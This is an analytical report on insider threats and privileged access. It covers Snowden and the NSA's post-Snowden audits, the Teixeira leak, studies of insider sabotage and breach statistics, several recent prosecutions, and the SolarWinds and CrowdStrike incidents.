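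The intelligence agencies' own leaders provided better evidence against the figure of 1.5 million. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received documents from Snowden, collected their statements in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said officials assumed Snowden had taken everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. The committee cites a later NSA paper, which may rest on better evidence, but the reasoning is not public. The true number could be much lower. Snowden's reply explains why he handled so many files, but not his searches of colleagues' drives or his evening trips to his old desk.

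The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents because it could not tell which ones Snowden had passed on. Part of the harm from a defection therefore depends on how much the insider could access, even if he took much less. The intelligence agencies, by contrast, assessed the published documents and had no plans to assess most of the others, which worried the committee.

According to the committee, the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars dealing with the consequences by 2016 and would eventually spend billions. Techdirt objects that much of this money went to investigating the breach and preventing another, and it does not blame Snowden for those costs. The objection is partly fair, since the weaknesses existed before he used them. But the committee also counts money spent on rebuilding lost intelligence capabilities. It says that the disclosures ended some sources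 of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that the Defense Department had identified 13 high-risk issues. Nearly all the supporting examples are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check them.

Gellman accepts that the disclosures did some damage but believes they did much more good. He also questions what should count as damage. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres after he and a colleague reported that the NSA was breaking into such links at large internet companies. The encryption deprived the NSA of a source of intelligence but also gave the companies' customers some privacy.

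Gellman also complained that four of the six examples of Snowden's dishonesty in the committee's summary were egregiously false. For instance, the committee said that Snowden never obtained a high-school equivalency qualification, but Gellman had seen the official record of his passing the test. emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a critical reading of the full version released in December 2016, notes that the summary remained unchanged. Snowden said the full version was "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). These mistakes concern Snowden's biography, and the account of his access draws on separate NSA records. Still, they suggest that the committee did not check everything it was told.

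### Why "defection" does not settle whether he was right

The committee argues that Snowden was not legally a whistleblower, because he took documents to the press and never made a formal complaint about surveillance. It says he could have come to the committee, and that existing rules protected contractors. The last claim is weaker than it sounds, because the committee concedes that the main whistleblower statute did not explicitly forbid reprisals, and relies on a Defense Department regulation to fill the gap. emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI’s Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* quotes Patrick Eddington, who says the committee had itself blocked an attempt to extend protections to intelligence contractors in 2012.

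Later court rulings support the view that at least some of the disclosures served the public. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Congress ended that collection by statute the following month. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), another appeals court held that the programme had been illegal and might have been unconstitutional, but upheld the defendants' convictions. To bring the *Clapper* case, the American Civil Liberties Union had to show that the NSA was collecting its records, and the order to Verizon that Snowden disclosed helped it do so.

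These rulings concern one programme, so they do not show that Snowden was right to take documents about military capabilities, if he took as many as the committee says, or to give journalists a large amount of material they would never publish.

Snowden and the committee agree that he defected, since he knowingly acted against the agency's wishes. Someone can accept this and still argue that he was justified because the agency was breaking the law and had hidden this from the public. The NSA's security problem was the same either way, because controls that missed Snowden would probably also have missed a spy in the same job. But tighter controls would also have prevented the disclosures that allowed the courts to rule on bulk collection. For anyone who thinks those disclosures did more good than harm, this is a drawback of the reforms that followed.

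### Forty measures to "Secure the Net"

In June 2013 the NSA began a programme of 40 security measures called Secure-the-Net. Two months later its director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting the number of its system administrators by about 90%. The NSA wanted all 40 measures finished by June 2015, and that month it told Congress that it had completed 34.

Congress asked for an independent check, which the Department of Defense Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms* (Kahn, 2017) records that the report became public the following year, after the New York Times sued for it. The auditors chose seven privileged-access measures they considered especially important. They visited four sites, in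 the Washington area, Texas, Utah and North Carolina, but not the Hawaii centre where Snowden had worked.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Done: the NSA sorted administrators into tiers with different levels of access |
| Assess how many system administrators it had | Done: it also removed rights from some who did not need them |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done: some server racks stood unlocked |
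| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways when logging in | Partly done: the NSA left out some high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done |

The NSA did best on the measures that involved writing a policy or sorting people into categories, and worst on those that involved reducing the number of people with privileged access or monitoring what they did. The tiers were a real improvement because they limit what each administrator can reach. This matters more than the number of administrators, since one person with power over everything is more dangerous than ten people with power over one server each.

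Leaving racks unlocked can remove much of the value of a two-person rule. The NSA controlled who entered the room, but people already inside could reach equipment that should have been locked. The Department of Defense Inspector General also found that the NSA had no formal process for deciding which of its second-tier administrators should get the stricter login first.

### How the numbers rose again

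Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials told the auditors that they had kept the names by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. In June 2013 the agency gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure that it later could not support.

Between July and September 2013 the NSA removed privileged access from a group of users. One senior official described the removal as arbitrary. Users who wanted their access back had to explain why by email, and the agency says it considered each request before restoring access. It did not make its other privileged users reapply. The NSA had already recorded the measure as complete in July 2013.

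The auditors found a "continued and consistent increase" in the number of privileged users once people started to re-enrol. They thought the NSA should have used the count from this exercise as a starting point for reductions, but the NSA had reported the count itself as a reduction.

Much the same happened with "data transfer agents", the people allowed to move data on removable media, which was the kind of transfer the House committee most wanted to control. The NSA kept its list of these agents by hand, and the list had become corrupted in the months before the disclosures. In January 2014 the agency made everyone reapply, and by March it had received fewer requests than its old estimate. It declared the measure complete, although it could not support that estimate. The number of approved agents then rose steadily over the next twelve months. A senior official told the auditors that the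 exercise was meant to overhaul the vetting of these agents, not to reduce their number.

The figures are blacked out, so the public cannot tell how large the increases were. The NSA also had no reliable earlier count, so no one can say with confidence whether it ended up with more privileged users than it had in Snowden's time.

The increases may have a fairly innocent explanation. After the cut, the NSA still needed people to install software and repair servers, and many of those who lost their rights probably had good reasons to ask for them back. A manager who refuses such a request may stop urgent work the same day, while the risk from granting it is small and distant. The auditors did, however, find that approvers needed more consistent procedures, and they recommended that the NSA regularly compare its number of privileged users with what its missions required. Without such a check,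 each reasonable approval adds to the total and nothing reduces it, much as in the network that Dunagan and colleagues mapped.

Secure-the-Net was a poor test of least privilege. The NSA had no baseline and introduced many measures at once, and the auditors checked whether it had carried them out, not whether insiders could now do less damage. The audit is better evidence about how hard it is to reduce access in a large organisation than about how much doing so improves safety.

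### The NSA's reply

The NSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but thought the tone was unfair. Its chief information officer called the progress "a good news story", given that the agency had kept up its intelligence work throughout. He said the agency's needs changed daily and government policy had moved from restricting information to sharing it, a pressure the FBI had also felt after September 2001. He added that no set of controls could eliminate the risk from insiders, and the auditors agreed.

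The auditors and the NSA disagreed most sharply over planning. The auditors wrote that the NSA had cared more about taking action than about working out which risks to reduce, and they declined the NSA's request to describe this as urgency. The NSA had a point about the summer of 2013, when it did not know whether another Snowden was at work, and removing rights before assessing the risks was a sensible emergency step. It is harder to excuse the agency for treating that step as the finished reform. It did not complete an assessment of the risks to its systems until April 2016.

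When the audit became public, the NSA told FCW's *Watchdog* that it operated in one of the most complicated computing environments in the world and had continued to improve its security.

By then the auditors were already working on a second report, and the NSA's response to that one was more contrite. In the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), most of which is blacked out, the agency accepts that it had lacked a prioritised strategy, had not fully carried out its plans and had weak internal controls. It also plausibly attributes some of these problems to how it was organised. Until August 2016 its chief information officer directly managed only part of its computing and other directorates ran the rest, which would have made it hard even to count the administrators. The NSA then put all its networks under one directorate.

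The NSA had also changed its stated goal for administrators, and now wanted to ensure that none of them could act unobserved or cover their tracks. This is more realistic than a 90% cut, because the agency will always need many powerful users, but it depends on the monitoring technology that the first audit had found incomplete. The second group of auditors told the NSA to check whether the measures it had reported as complete met their goals. They also found that it had carried out fewer random inspections of people passing through its entrances after starting its new security programme.

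In 2018, the NSA had still not carried out its plans for multi-person control of data centres and equipment rooms, according to a report by its inspector general. The report is described in a news article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

### Jack Teixeira, ten years later

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting secret intelligence on the chat service Discord, including documents about the war in Ukraine. He had been sharing intelligence there since 2022, and seems mainly to have wanted to impress a small group of online friends. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

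Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit at a base on Cape Cod. The job gave him a top-secret clearance and an account on the intelligence agencies' shared network, one of the two networks Snowden had copied documents from. Like Hanssen, he did not need special technical privileges to find what he wanted. He read intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his work. At first he typed out their contents for his friends, and later he photographed printed copies, so controls on removable storage would not have stopped him.

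The Air Force Inspector General reported in December 2023 that the unit had given its computer staff weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The Inspector General thought these briefings went beyond what the staff needed and made it less clear to colleagues when they should question someone's interest in a secret. Night-shift workers spent hours unsupervised, and nobody monitored what they printed.

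In September 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence, and managers told him to stop. In October they also told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 someone again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. He kept his access throughout. According to the Inspector General, a few members of the unit knew much about what he was doing and deliberately did not report all of it, because they feared security officials would overreact.

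Teixeira's case shows that ten years after Snowden, a junior computer worker elsewhere in the defence system could still read far more than his job required, though it does not test Secure-the-Net directly because he did not work for the NSA. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The Inspector General concluded that if any of those who knew the most had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

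## Administrators and security staff who attacked those they served

Hanssen and Snowden took secrets from intelligence agencies. Ordinary companies face the same risk from the people who run or secure their computers. A 2005 study of sabotage cases and Verizon's yearly data breach counts give some idea of how often insiders do harm and how much it costs, though both sources have large gaps.

### Forty-nine cases of sabotage

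Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider used a computer to damage an American organisation or someone connected with it. The researchers came from the US Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud, and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They found their cases in news archives, court databases and Secret Service files, and left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information. They traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first thought of causing it.

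Of these insiders, 86% held technical posts, and system administrators were the largest group, at 38%. When hired, 57% received administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access. But only 43% still had authorised access when they attacked. Employers had already disabled access for 31%. The remaining 26% had left, but their employers had failed to disable their access.

The 26% show why access should be revoked promptly. The 31% are more worrying because they got in even though their employers had tried to shut them out. One organisation fired a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but it forgot about his remote access through the firewall and didn't change the password of the root account, which controls the whole machine. Although he no longer had any granted access, his reachable access had hardly changed. He came back after business hours and put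 the system out of action for three days.

Across all the cases, a third of the insiders used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had secretly created. Others logged in through accounts that several administrators shared. Keeney and colleagues could establish what had happened to shared passwords after an employee left in only 26 cases, and in 65% of those the organisation hadn't changed them. Dawn Cappelli, one of the study's authors, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005) that some employers never revoke access, while others go through the steps but miss one gap.

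Some insiders prepared their attacks before they left. At a defence manufacturer, an administrator angry about his shrinking role moved the software that ran production onto a single server, then bullied a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his coworkers, a *logic bomb* he had planted (hidden code that waits for a date or event before doing damage) deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Closing his account on his last day could not have prevented this, because the code was already in place. Keeney and colleagues recommend a two-person rule for administrators' changes, so that planting such code would require an accomplice.

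Losses on that scale were rare. About six in ten of the organisations lost nothing or up to $20,000, and only 2% lost more than $10 million. Most of these insiders had held privileged access at some point and were angry enough to commit a crime, yet did far less damage than they could have. Some may have lacked the skill or the time, and some probably only wanted to embarrass somebody.

Dismissal triggered 47% of the attacks, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. Four in five of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried someone before they attacked, and in 31% of cases someone else knew something about their plans or activities. The attacks were probably harder to foresee than these figures suggest. The worrying behaviour included lateness, arguments and poor work, which are common among employees who never sabotage anything, and the study did not compare the insiders with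 such employees.

Because of the same gap, the 90% with privileged access is not proof that privilege makes sabotage more likely or more harmful. People who know computers may be the ones who choose to take revenge through them. People without privileges may also attempt sabotage but do too little damage for anyone to call the police.

### How often insiders cause breaches, and how large the breaches are

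Verizon, an American telecommunications company, has a team that investigates data breaches for other companies. Its *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* drew on more than 500 of the team's cases from 2004 to 2007, in which thieves or careless employees had exposed some 230 million records. Outsiders had a part in 73% of the breaches, business partners in 39% and insiders in 18%. These shares overlap because 30% of the breaches involved more than one party.

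The insiders' breaches were fewer but much larger. TaoSecurity's *Verizon Business Report Speaks Volumes* (2008) gives the sizes, and Out-Law, a legal news service, confirms that the insider figure is a median. The last column below multiplies each share by the size as a crude measure of risk.

| Source of the breach | Share of breaches | Typical number of records | Share × size |
|---|---|---|---|
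| Outsiders | 73% | 30,000 | 21,900 |
| Insiders | 18% | 375,000 | 67,500 |
| Business partners | 39% | 187,500 | 73,125 |

On this measure insiders were about three times as great a risk as outsiders, although they caused a quarter as many breaches. The calculation is weak evidence because a median doesn't reflect the few enormous breaches that make up most of the total, and because a stolen card number and a medical file differ in value. Verizon also acknowledged that its caseload shaped the results, since a company is more likely to hire investigators after a network intrusion than after losing a laptop. More than half of the cases came from shops, restaurants and other food businesses.

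Verizon's latest edition, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), now combines the company's own investigations with data from many other contributors and covers more than 22,000 breaches. Outsiders were involved in 88% of them and insiders in 12%, down from 18% a year earlier. The 12% includes honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4% of breaches, about half its share in the 2024 edition, though Verizon thinks changes in who contributes data explain some of the fall.

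Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, for instance when an employee emailed company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33%, espionage in 4% and a grudge in 4%. System administrators made up 19% of all the insiders whose role Verizon knew, which is probably well above their share of most workforces. But that figure also includes insiders who made errors, and people who handle large amounts of data all day have more chances to expose it by accident.

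An employer could reasonably conclude from the 2026 figures that it should worry about outsiders first. Verizon largely agrees, but adds that a malicious employee with privileged access can occasionally do at least as much damage as an external attack.

### What the counts leave out

These figures all depend on somebody noticing the harm and reporting it. Keeney and colleagues say organisations keep quiet about insiders because the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is thin, or they fear the publicity. If small cases go unreported, the known cases will be more harmful than is typical of insider misuse.

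Undetected cases bias the figures in the opposite direction. Sabotage is easy to notice, and most of the attacks in the 2005 study were discovered because data looked wrong or a system stopped working. Customers, supervisors and other people outside the security staff noticed 71% of them. A patient thief leaves everything working and may use access that his employer gave him, which Verizon says makes such breaches very difficult to spot as they happen. Hanssen would not have appeared in any statistics for twenty years. There is no good way to tell whether the missing small cases outweigh the missing large ones.

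Verizon counts former employees as outsiders, but 59% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had already left their jobs. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to someone who shouldn't have it. A fired administrator who wipes a company's servers without copying anything would therefore count as an outsider who caused no breach, so Verizon's figures for insider breaches leave out the kind of attack that administrators are best placed to carry out.

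The most important comparison here is between insiders with different levels of access. A proper comparison requires knowing how many people held each level, how many of them defected and how much damage each defection did. Neither Keeney and colleagues' percentages nor Verizon's break losses down by level of access, and few other studies do. Companies rarely know how many people hold each level, and the NSA found it had the same problem when it tried to count its own administrators. Individual prosecutions can't supply these figures, but they do show how particular people used their access to do damage.

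### The Akhter brothers and a dismissal by video call

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. On 18 February 2025, Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, they set out to harm the company and its customers immediately after they were fired. They blocked other people from changing databases, deleted about 96 databases and destroyed evidence.

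The Justice Department says the deletions took several hours. Gadget Review's *Former Federal Contractor Wiped 96 Government Databases in Revenge Attack* gives 56 minutes, but the prosecutors' account is safer to rely on. The databases included records of the public's requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info*, which cites the indictment. When the Justice Department announced the verdict, it did not estimate the loss in dollars or say how much of the data Opexus had recovered.

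On 7 May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and possessing a firearm as a felon. He faced up to 21 years in prison and was due to be sentenced on 9 September. The verdict did not cover Muneeb, whom the Justice Department had accused in the indictment of deleting the databases himself.

The most obvious missing control was prompt revocation of access. Opexus chose when to hold the meeting, so it could have closed both brothers' accounts as the call began, but at least one login they could use must still have worked afterwards. Keeney and colleagues had advised employers twenty years earlier to deactivate accounts, authorisations and remote connections as soon as somebody's employment ends.

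Revoking access late is especially dangerous because the dismissal itself gives the person a motive to attack. The brothers could have damaged the databases at any time while they had access, but prosecutors say they started deleting them only after losing their jobs. Unlike the NSA's working administrators, dismissed employees no longer need any access, so the employer loses nothing by revoking it immediately except perhaps a tidy handover.

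Prompt revocation would not have prevented everything the brothers did. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the dismissal, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles claims of discrimination at work. The person had filed it through the commission's website, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked up the password in the database and gave it to Muneeb, and it was later used to open the complainant's email without permission. A website can check passwords by storing only a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. If this site had done so, Sohaib could not easily have obtained the password from the database.

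Separation of duties might also have limited the deletions. Few jobs require one person to erase dozens of customers' databases in an afternoon, so a company can require a second person's approval, or hold deleted data for some days before erasing it permanently. It can also keep backups under an account that the database administrators don't control, which would have helped the defence manufacturer too. These measures slow routine maintenance a little, but they work even if the company has forgotten to revoke someone's login.

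Vetting had also failed. CyberScoop reports that the brothers pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and to conspiring to hack into the State Department, crimes they committed while working as government contractors. Muneeb was sentenced to 39 months and Sohaib to 24. A search of court records should have turned this up before Opexus gave either of them access to government data. Because the company found out later, it had to dismiss two convicted hackers who already had access to its systems.

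The agencies whose data disappeared were in a weaker position than Opexus because they could not close the accounts themselves. This arrangement is common. Verizon's 2026 report found that suppliers and other third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches it covered. In a sample of suppliers' cloud systems, fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Verizon has some sympathy for the people responsible, because cloud systems have so many separate permissions that working out the minimum for each user in the time available is nearly impossible.

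### Peter Williams and the exploits he was supposed to guard

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds flaws in widely used software and writes *exploits*, code that uses those flaws to break into devices. It sells the exploits to the US government and close allies. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

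Over about three years, Williams took at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. That figure covers the code's value to the company but not the harm to anyone whose phone or computer the broker's customers broke into, which would be very hard to trace.

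According to the court papers, Williams had wide access to the company's secure network and carried the code out on a portable drive. He was still in his post at the time, so revoking access when employees leave would not have stopped him. Limits on removable storage and a second person's approval for each transfer, which the House committee wanted at the NSA, might have. These controls are hard to apply to a general manager, because the person approving his transfers probably works for him.

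He also may not have needed access to the code at all. Someone can run a business that sells exploits, set its budget and manage its staff without being able to copy the product. Technical managers often keep such access from earlier jobs or because they review their engineers' work, and some of them need it. But under least privilege, somebody would at least have had to give a reason for his access.

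Trenchant learned in 2024 that some of its code had leaked, and Williams oversaw the internal investigation. Like Hanssen, he was in a position to watch a search for the person who was in fact himself. An outside investigator would have cost little compared with $35 million. The company had no strong reason to suspect its general manager at that stage, which is a reason to decide who will investigate leaks before one occurs.

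The company could not revoke the stolen code. A buyer can use an exploit until the maker of the affected software fixes the flaw. L3Harris could have reported the flaws to the makers, but fixing them would also have made the exploits useless to Trenchant and its government customers.

### The incident responders who joined BlackCat

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them, often while threatening to publish stolen data. Attacked companies hire specialist firms to remove the intruders and sometimes to negotiate with them. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at one such firm, Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for another, DigitalMint.

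Between April and December 2023, Goldberg and Martin, together with another DigitalMint negotiator, carried out ransomware attacks on several American companies. They used software from BlackCat, a gang that supplied its tools to partners for a share of the proceeds, and agreed to pay the gang 20% of any ransom. One victim paid them about $1.2 million in bitcoin. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiracy to commit extortion, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

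We learn the least about privileged access from this case, although it looks like the worst betrayal of the three, since the men's profession exists to help people in exactly their victims' position. Prosecutors stressed the men's skill and experience in securing computers, and the attacks they admitted did not depend on privileged access to the victims' systems. If the victims had granted them no access, the men were well-trained outsiders and their attacks were not defection in the sense used here. The controls that mattered were ordinary defences against intruders.

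Their employers could have done very little to stop them by limiting access, because neither man needed his firm's systems to rent ransomware from a gang. A responder who loses his work accounts every evening can still use his own computer and his knowledge of how companies detect intruders. Vetting and rules about outside work might help.

A ransomware negotiator may know how much insurance the client has and how much it is willing to pay, and a gang that learned both figures would know what to demand. The client can limit this risk by withholding the policy limit until the negotiator needs it and by having someone else approve the final offer. Both precautions may slow the bargaining while the client can't open its own files.

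### What people still know after their accounts close

An employer cannot and should not take back a departing employee's general skills, but it can make the employee's knowledge of its weaknesses out of date by fixing them. One insider in the 2005 study had found a flaw in his employer's system and reported it to management, who did nothing. After he lost his job, he used the flaw to get back in. The employer could have fixed it while he was still on the staff.

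Closing a former employee's account doesn't stop them from using a coworker's password if they remember it. A laid-off developer in the same study waited three weeks, then logged in as a former colleague, defaced the company's website and emailed its customers their own usernames and passwords. An investigation failed to identify him. About six weeks later he returned, reset every password on the network and changed 4,000 prices. The study recommends that coworkers change any password they might have shared with a person who leaves, even where company policy forbids sharing, because people share them anyway.

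An insider with sole knowledge of a system can be as dangerous as one with sole access to it. One company's lead developer made sure he held the only copy of the source code for a critical program. After the company demoted him and cut his pay, he wiped his laptop. The company took several months to recover the code from him and could not update the program in the meantime. Revoking his network access would not have helped, because only he had the code. The company needed a second copy, and another employee who understood the program, well before it decided to demote him.

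## SolarWinds and CrowdStrike: trusted software with deep access to many networks

The people in the cases so far chose to misuse their access, but software can do great damage even when nobody with access is disloyal. A firm that installs a program to run or protect its network gives that program privileged access, and thousands of other firms may have installed the same one. In 2020 attackers used an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software, to get into its customers' systems. In 2024 a mistake at CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million computers.

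### How a tampered update reached SolarWinds' customers

Technicians use SolarWinds' Orion to check whether a firm's servers, routers and other equipment are working. To do this, Orion has to connect to machines across the network, and firms often give it passwords to accounts with broad privileges. This makes Orion an insider with access to much of the firm's network.

The attackers, whom the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into SolarWinds in 2019 or earlier. According to SecurityWeek, they took over the automated system that turns source code into the finished Orion product. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert their own code. Between March and June 2020 they sent out Orion updates containing malicious code, later called Sunburst, that could let them take over the server running Orion.

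Customers could hardly tell these updates from genuine ones, because they came from SolarWinds through its usual channel. The attackers were outsiders, so vetting SolarWinds' employees would not have stopped them. Installing updates promptly normally protects customers by fixing known flaws, but here it exposed them.

### How many customers were exposed and how many were harmed

SolarWinds reported that only a small share of its customers downloaded the update, and that only a small share of those were hacked. Some early news reports suggested that the attack had affected all of the company's customers, and others counted everyone who had downloaded the update as a victim.

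| Customers | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | All of SolarWinds' customers |
| About 33,000 | Orion customers whom SolarWinds notified |
| Up to 18,000 | Customers who downloaded a tampered version |
| Fewer than 100 | Customers whom the attackers hacked through Sunburst |

SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* says the media mistook the number of customers who had downloaded the code, 18,000, for the number hacked. If its estimate of the number hacked is right, the attackers used their access to well under 1% of those customers.

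The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* gives three reasons for the difference. Many customers never installed the version they had downloaded. Others installed it on networks with no internet connection, where Sunburst could not contact the attackers. The attackers activated Sunburst on only a handful of the remaining networks. Krebs on Security (2020) thought the attackers would have had a fairly good idea as early as March which customers were worth their attention.

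SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, although it said the American government's estimates were consistent with its own. CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft had separately identified more than 40 customers whom the attackers actively targeted, and that the attackers used flaws in Microsoft and VMware products to spread once they were inside a network.

The number of victims is also a poor measure of how much they lost. A break-in at the US Treasury, one of the victims, could matter more than break-ins at a thousand small firms. Others included the Commerce Department and FireEye, a security company from which the attackers took sensitive tools. Even customers whom the attackers ignored had to check whether anyone had used the update to break in. The Defense Department similarly had to investigate the documents Snowden might have taken.

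The attackers' choices seem to have limited the harm at least as much as the customers' defences did. Spies want to stay hidden, and each additional victim makes detection more likely. Attackers who wanted to cause disruption could have used the same access to wipe servers at thousands of organisations.

The isolated networks are the best evidence here for limiting access, because they were safe whether or not the attackers wanted to get in. Most firms can't cut their monitoring software off from the internet completely, but they can restrict its server to the few outside addresses it needs. Someone then has to keep the list up to date, and some features will stop working when it is wrong.

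### Why security software runs in the kernel

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on each computer they want to protect. Part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and controls the disks, network connections and every other program.

Ordinary programs run in *user mode*, where the kernel keeps them apart. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes the word processor and everything else keeps running. When the same error happens inside the kernel, Windows stops the entire computer, because continuing might corrupt the user's data.

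CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company accepts this risk. From the kernel, the sensor can see programs starting and files changing anywhere on the computer. It can also block malicious programs before they run and malicious files before Windows writes them to disk. And it can load early enough during startup to catch malware that launches before any user-mode program.

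Microsoft's rules are another reason security software runs in the kernel. Sophos, a British security company, has five *drivers* (software that runs in the kernel) on Windows. Two intercept file and program activity, and two intercept network traffic. The fifth loads early in startup, and Microsoft requires a driver of this kind from any company that wants to register its antivirus product with Windows and have it replace Microsoft's own.

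### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor, which go through a long series of tests ending with certification by Microsoft. It also sends out files of detection rules from its own servers, so that the sensor can recognise new kinds of attack without a change to its code. One of these files, Channel File 291, caused the crash.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

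For five months this made no difference, because every rule of the new type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there, so they could not catch the mistake. The new rule type passed a stress test, and the first few rule files that used it worked on customers' computers.

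On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which specified what the twenty-first field should contain. A checking program approved the file because it relied on the definition, which called for 21 values. On each customer's computer, the sensor then looked for a twenty-first value in a list of 20. It had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, so it read whatever was next in memory and treated that as the address of some text. The address was invalid, and because the error occurred in the kernel, Windows crashed.

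Although the file was configuration data and contained no code, as CrowdStrike stresses, it controlled what kernel code did, so a bad file could crash a computer as surely as a bad driver could. Microsoft could not have caught the bad file during certification, because it certifies each sensor version with the rule files that exist at the time. In effect, customers had given CrowdStrike standing access to change how part of their kernel behaved, and Microsoft had tested only some of the ways CrowdStrike could use that access.

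The flaw let the sensor read memory it should not have, but CrowdStrike says it did not allow anyone to write to memory at will. An attacker who controlled the company's updates could have done worse than crash the machines, for instance by erasing their disks.

### A slow recovery and an uncertain bill

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The affected devices included machines at hospitals and airlines. According to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*, Microsoft said the disruption was so large because many of the companies using CrowdStrike provided critical services. Organisations are more likely to buy such protection when an intrusion would cause serious harm, and at many of them an outage would too.

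CrowdStrike could withdraw the bad file from its servers in moments and soon had a corrected one, but many computers could not get it. Each time they restarted, they loaded the sensor, read the bad file and crashed again. A news article reposted in aggregoctt's *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe* explains that they crashed too early in startup to download the correction. Technicians often had to start each machine in a repair mode and delete the file by hand.

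According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a gap within normal weekly variation. These percentages make the recovery look a little faster than it was because they include computers that never crashed. An airline could also have its sensors back online while its crews and aircraft were still in the wrong cities.

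The best-known loss estimate comes from Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages. It put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion. The figure comes from a model, not from the companies' accounts, and it excludes Microsoft, smaller companies, most of the rest of the world, and losses to patients and travellers. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million, but it was seeking compensation from CrowdStrike and so had a reason to estimate high.

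### Identical components fail together

Suppose a firm has 1,000 computers, and each one breaks down on average once in 1,000 days. If the breakdowns are unrelated, the firm has about one a day, which a technician can fix in a morning. If they all have the same cause, the firm may go almost three years without a breakdown and then lose all 1,000 computers at once. The average is the same in both cases, but a team that can repair 20 computers a day needs 50 working days to recover from the second.

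Spare equipment doesn't help much if it has the same fault. A hospital with a backup server will lose both servers if they run the same sensor and receive the same faulty file. Shared failures are easy to underestimate because the backup does protect the hospital against the breakdowns it usually sees.

The outage did not affect computers with different software. Linux and macOS machines kept working because they do not use Channel File 291, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organisation that ran some essential services on those systems, or protected some Windows machines with another company's product, could have kept part of its work going.

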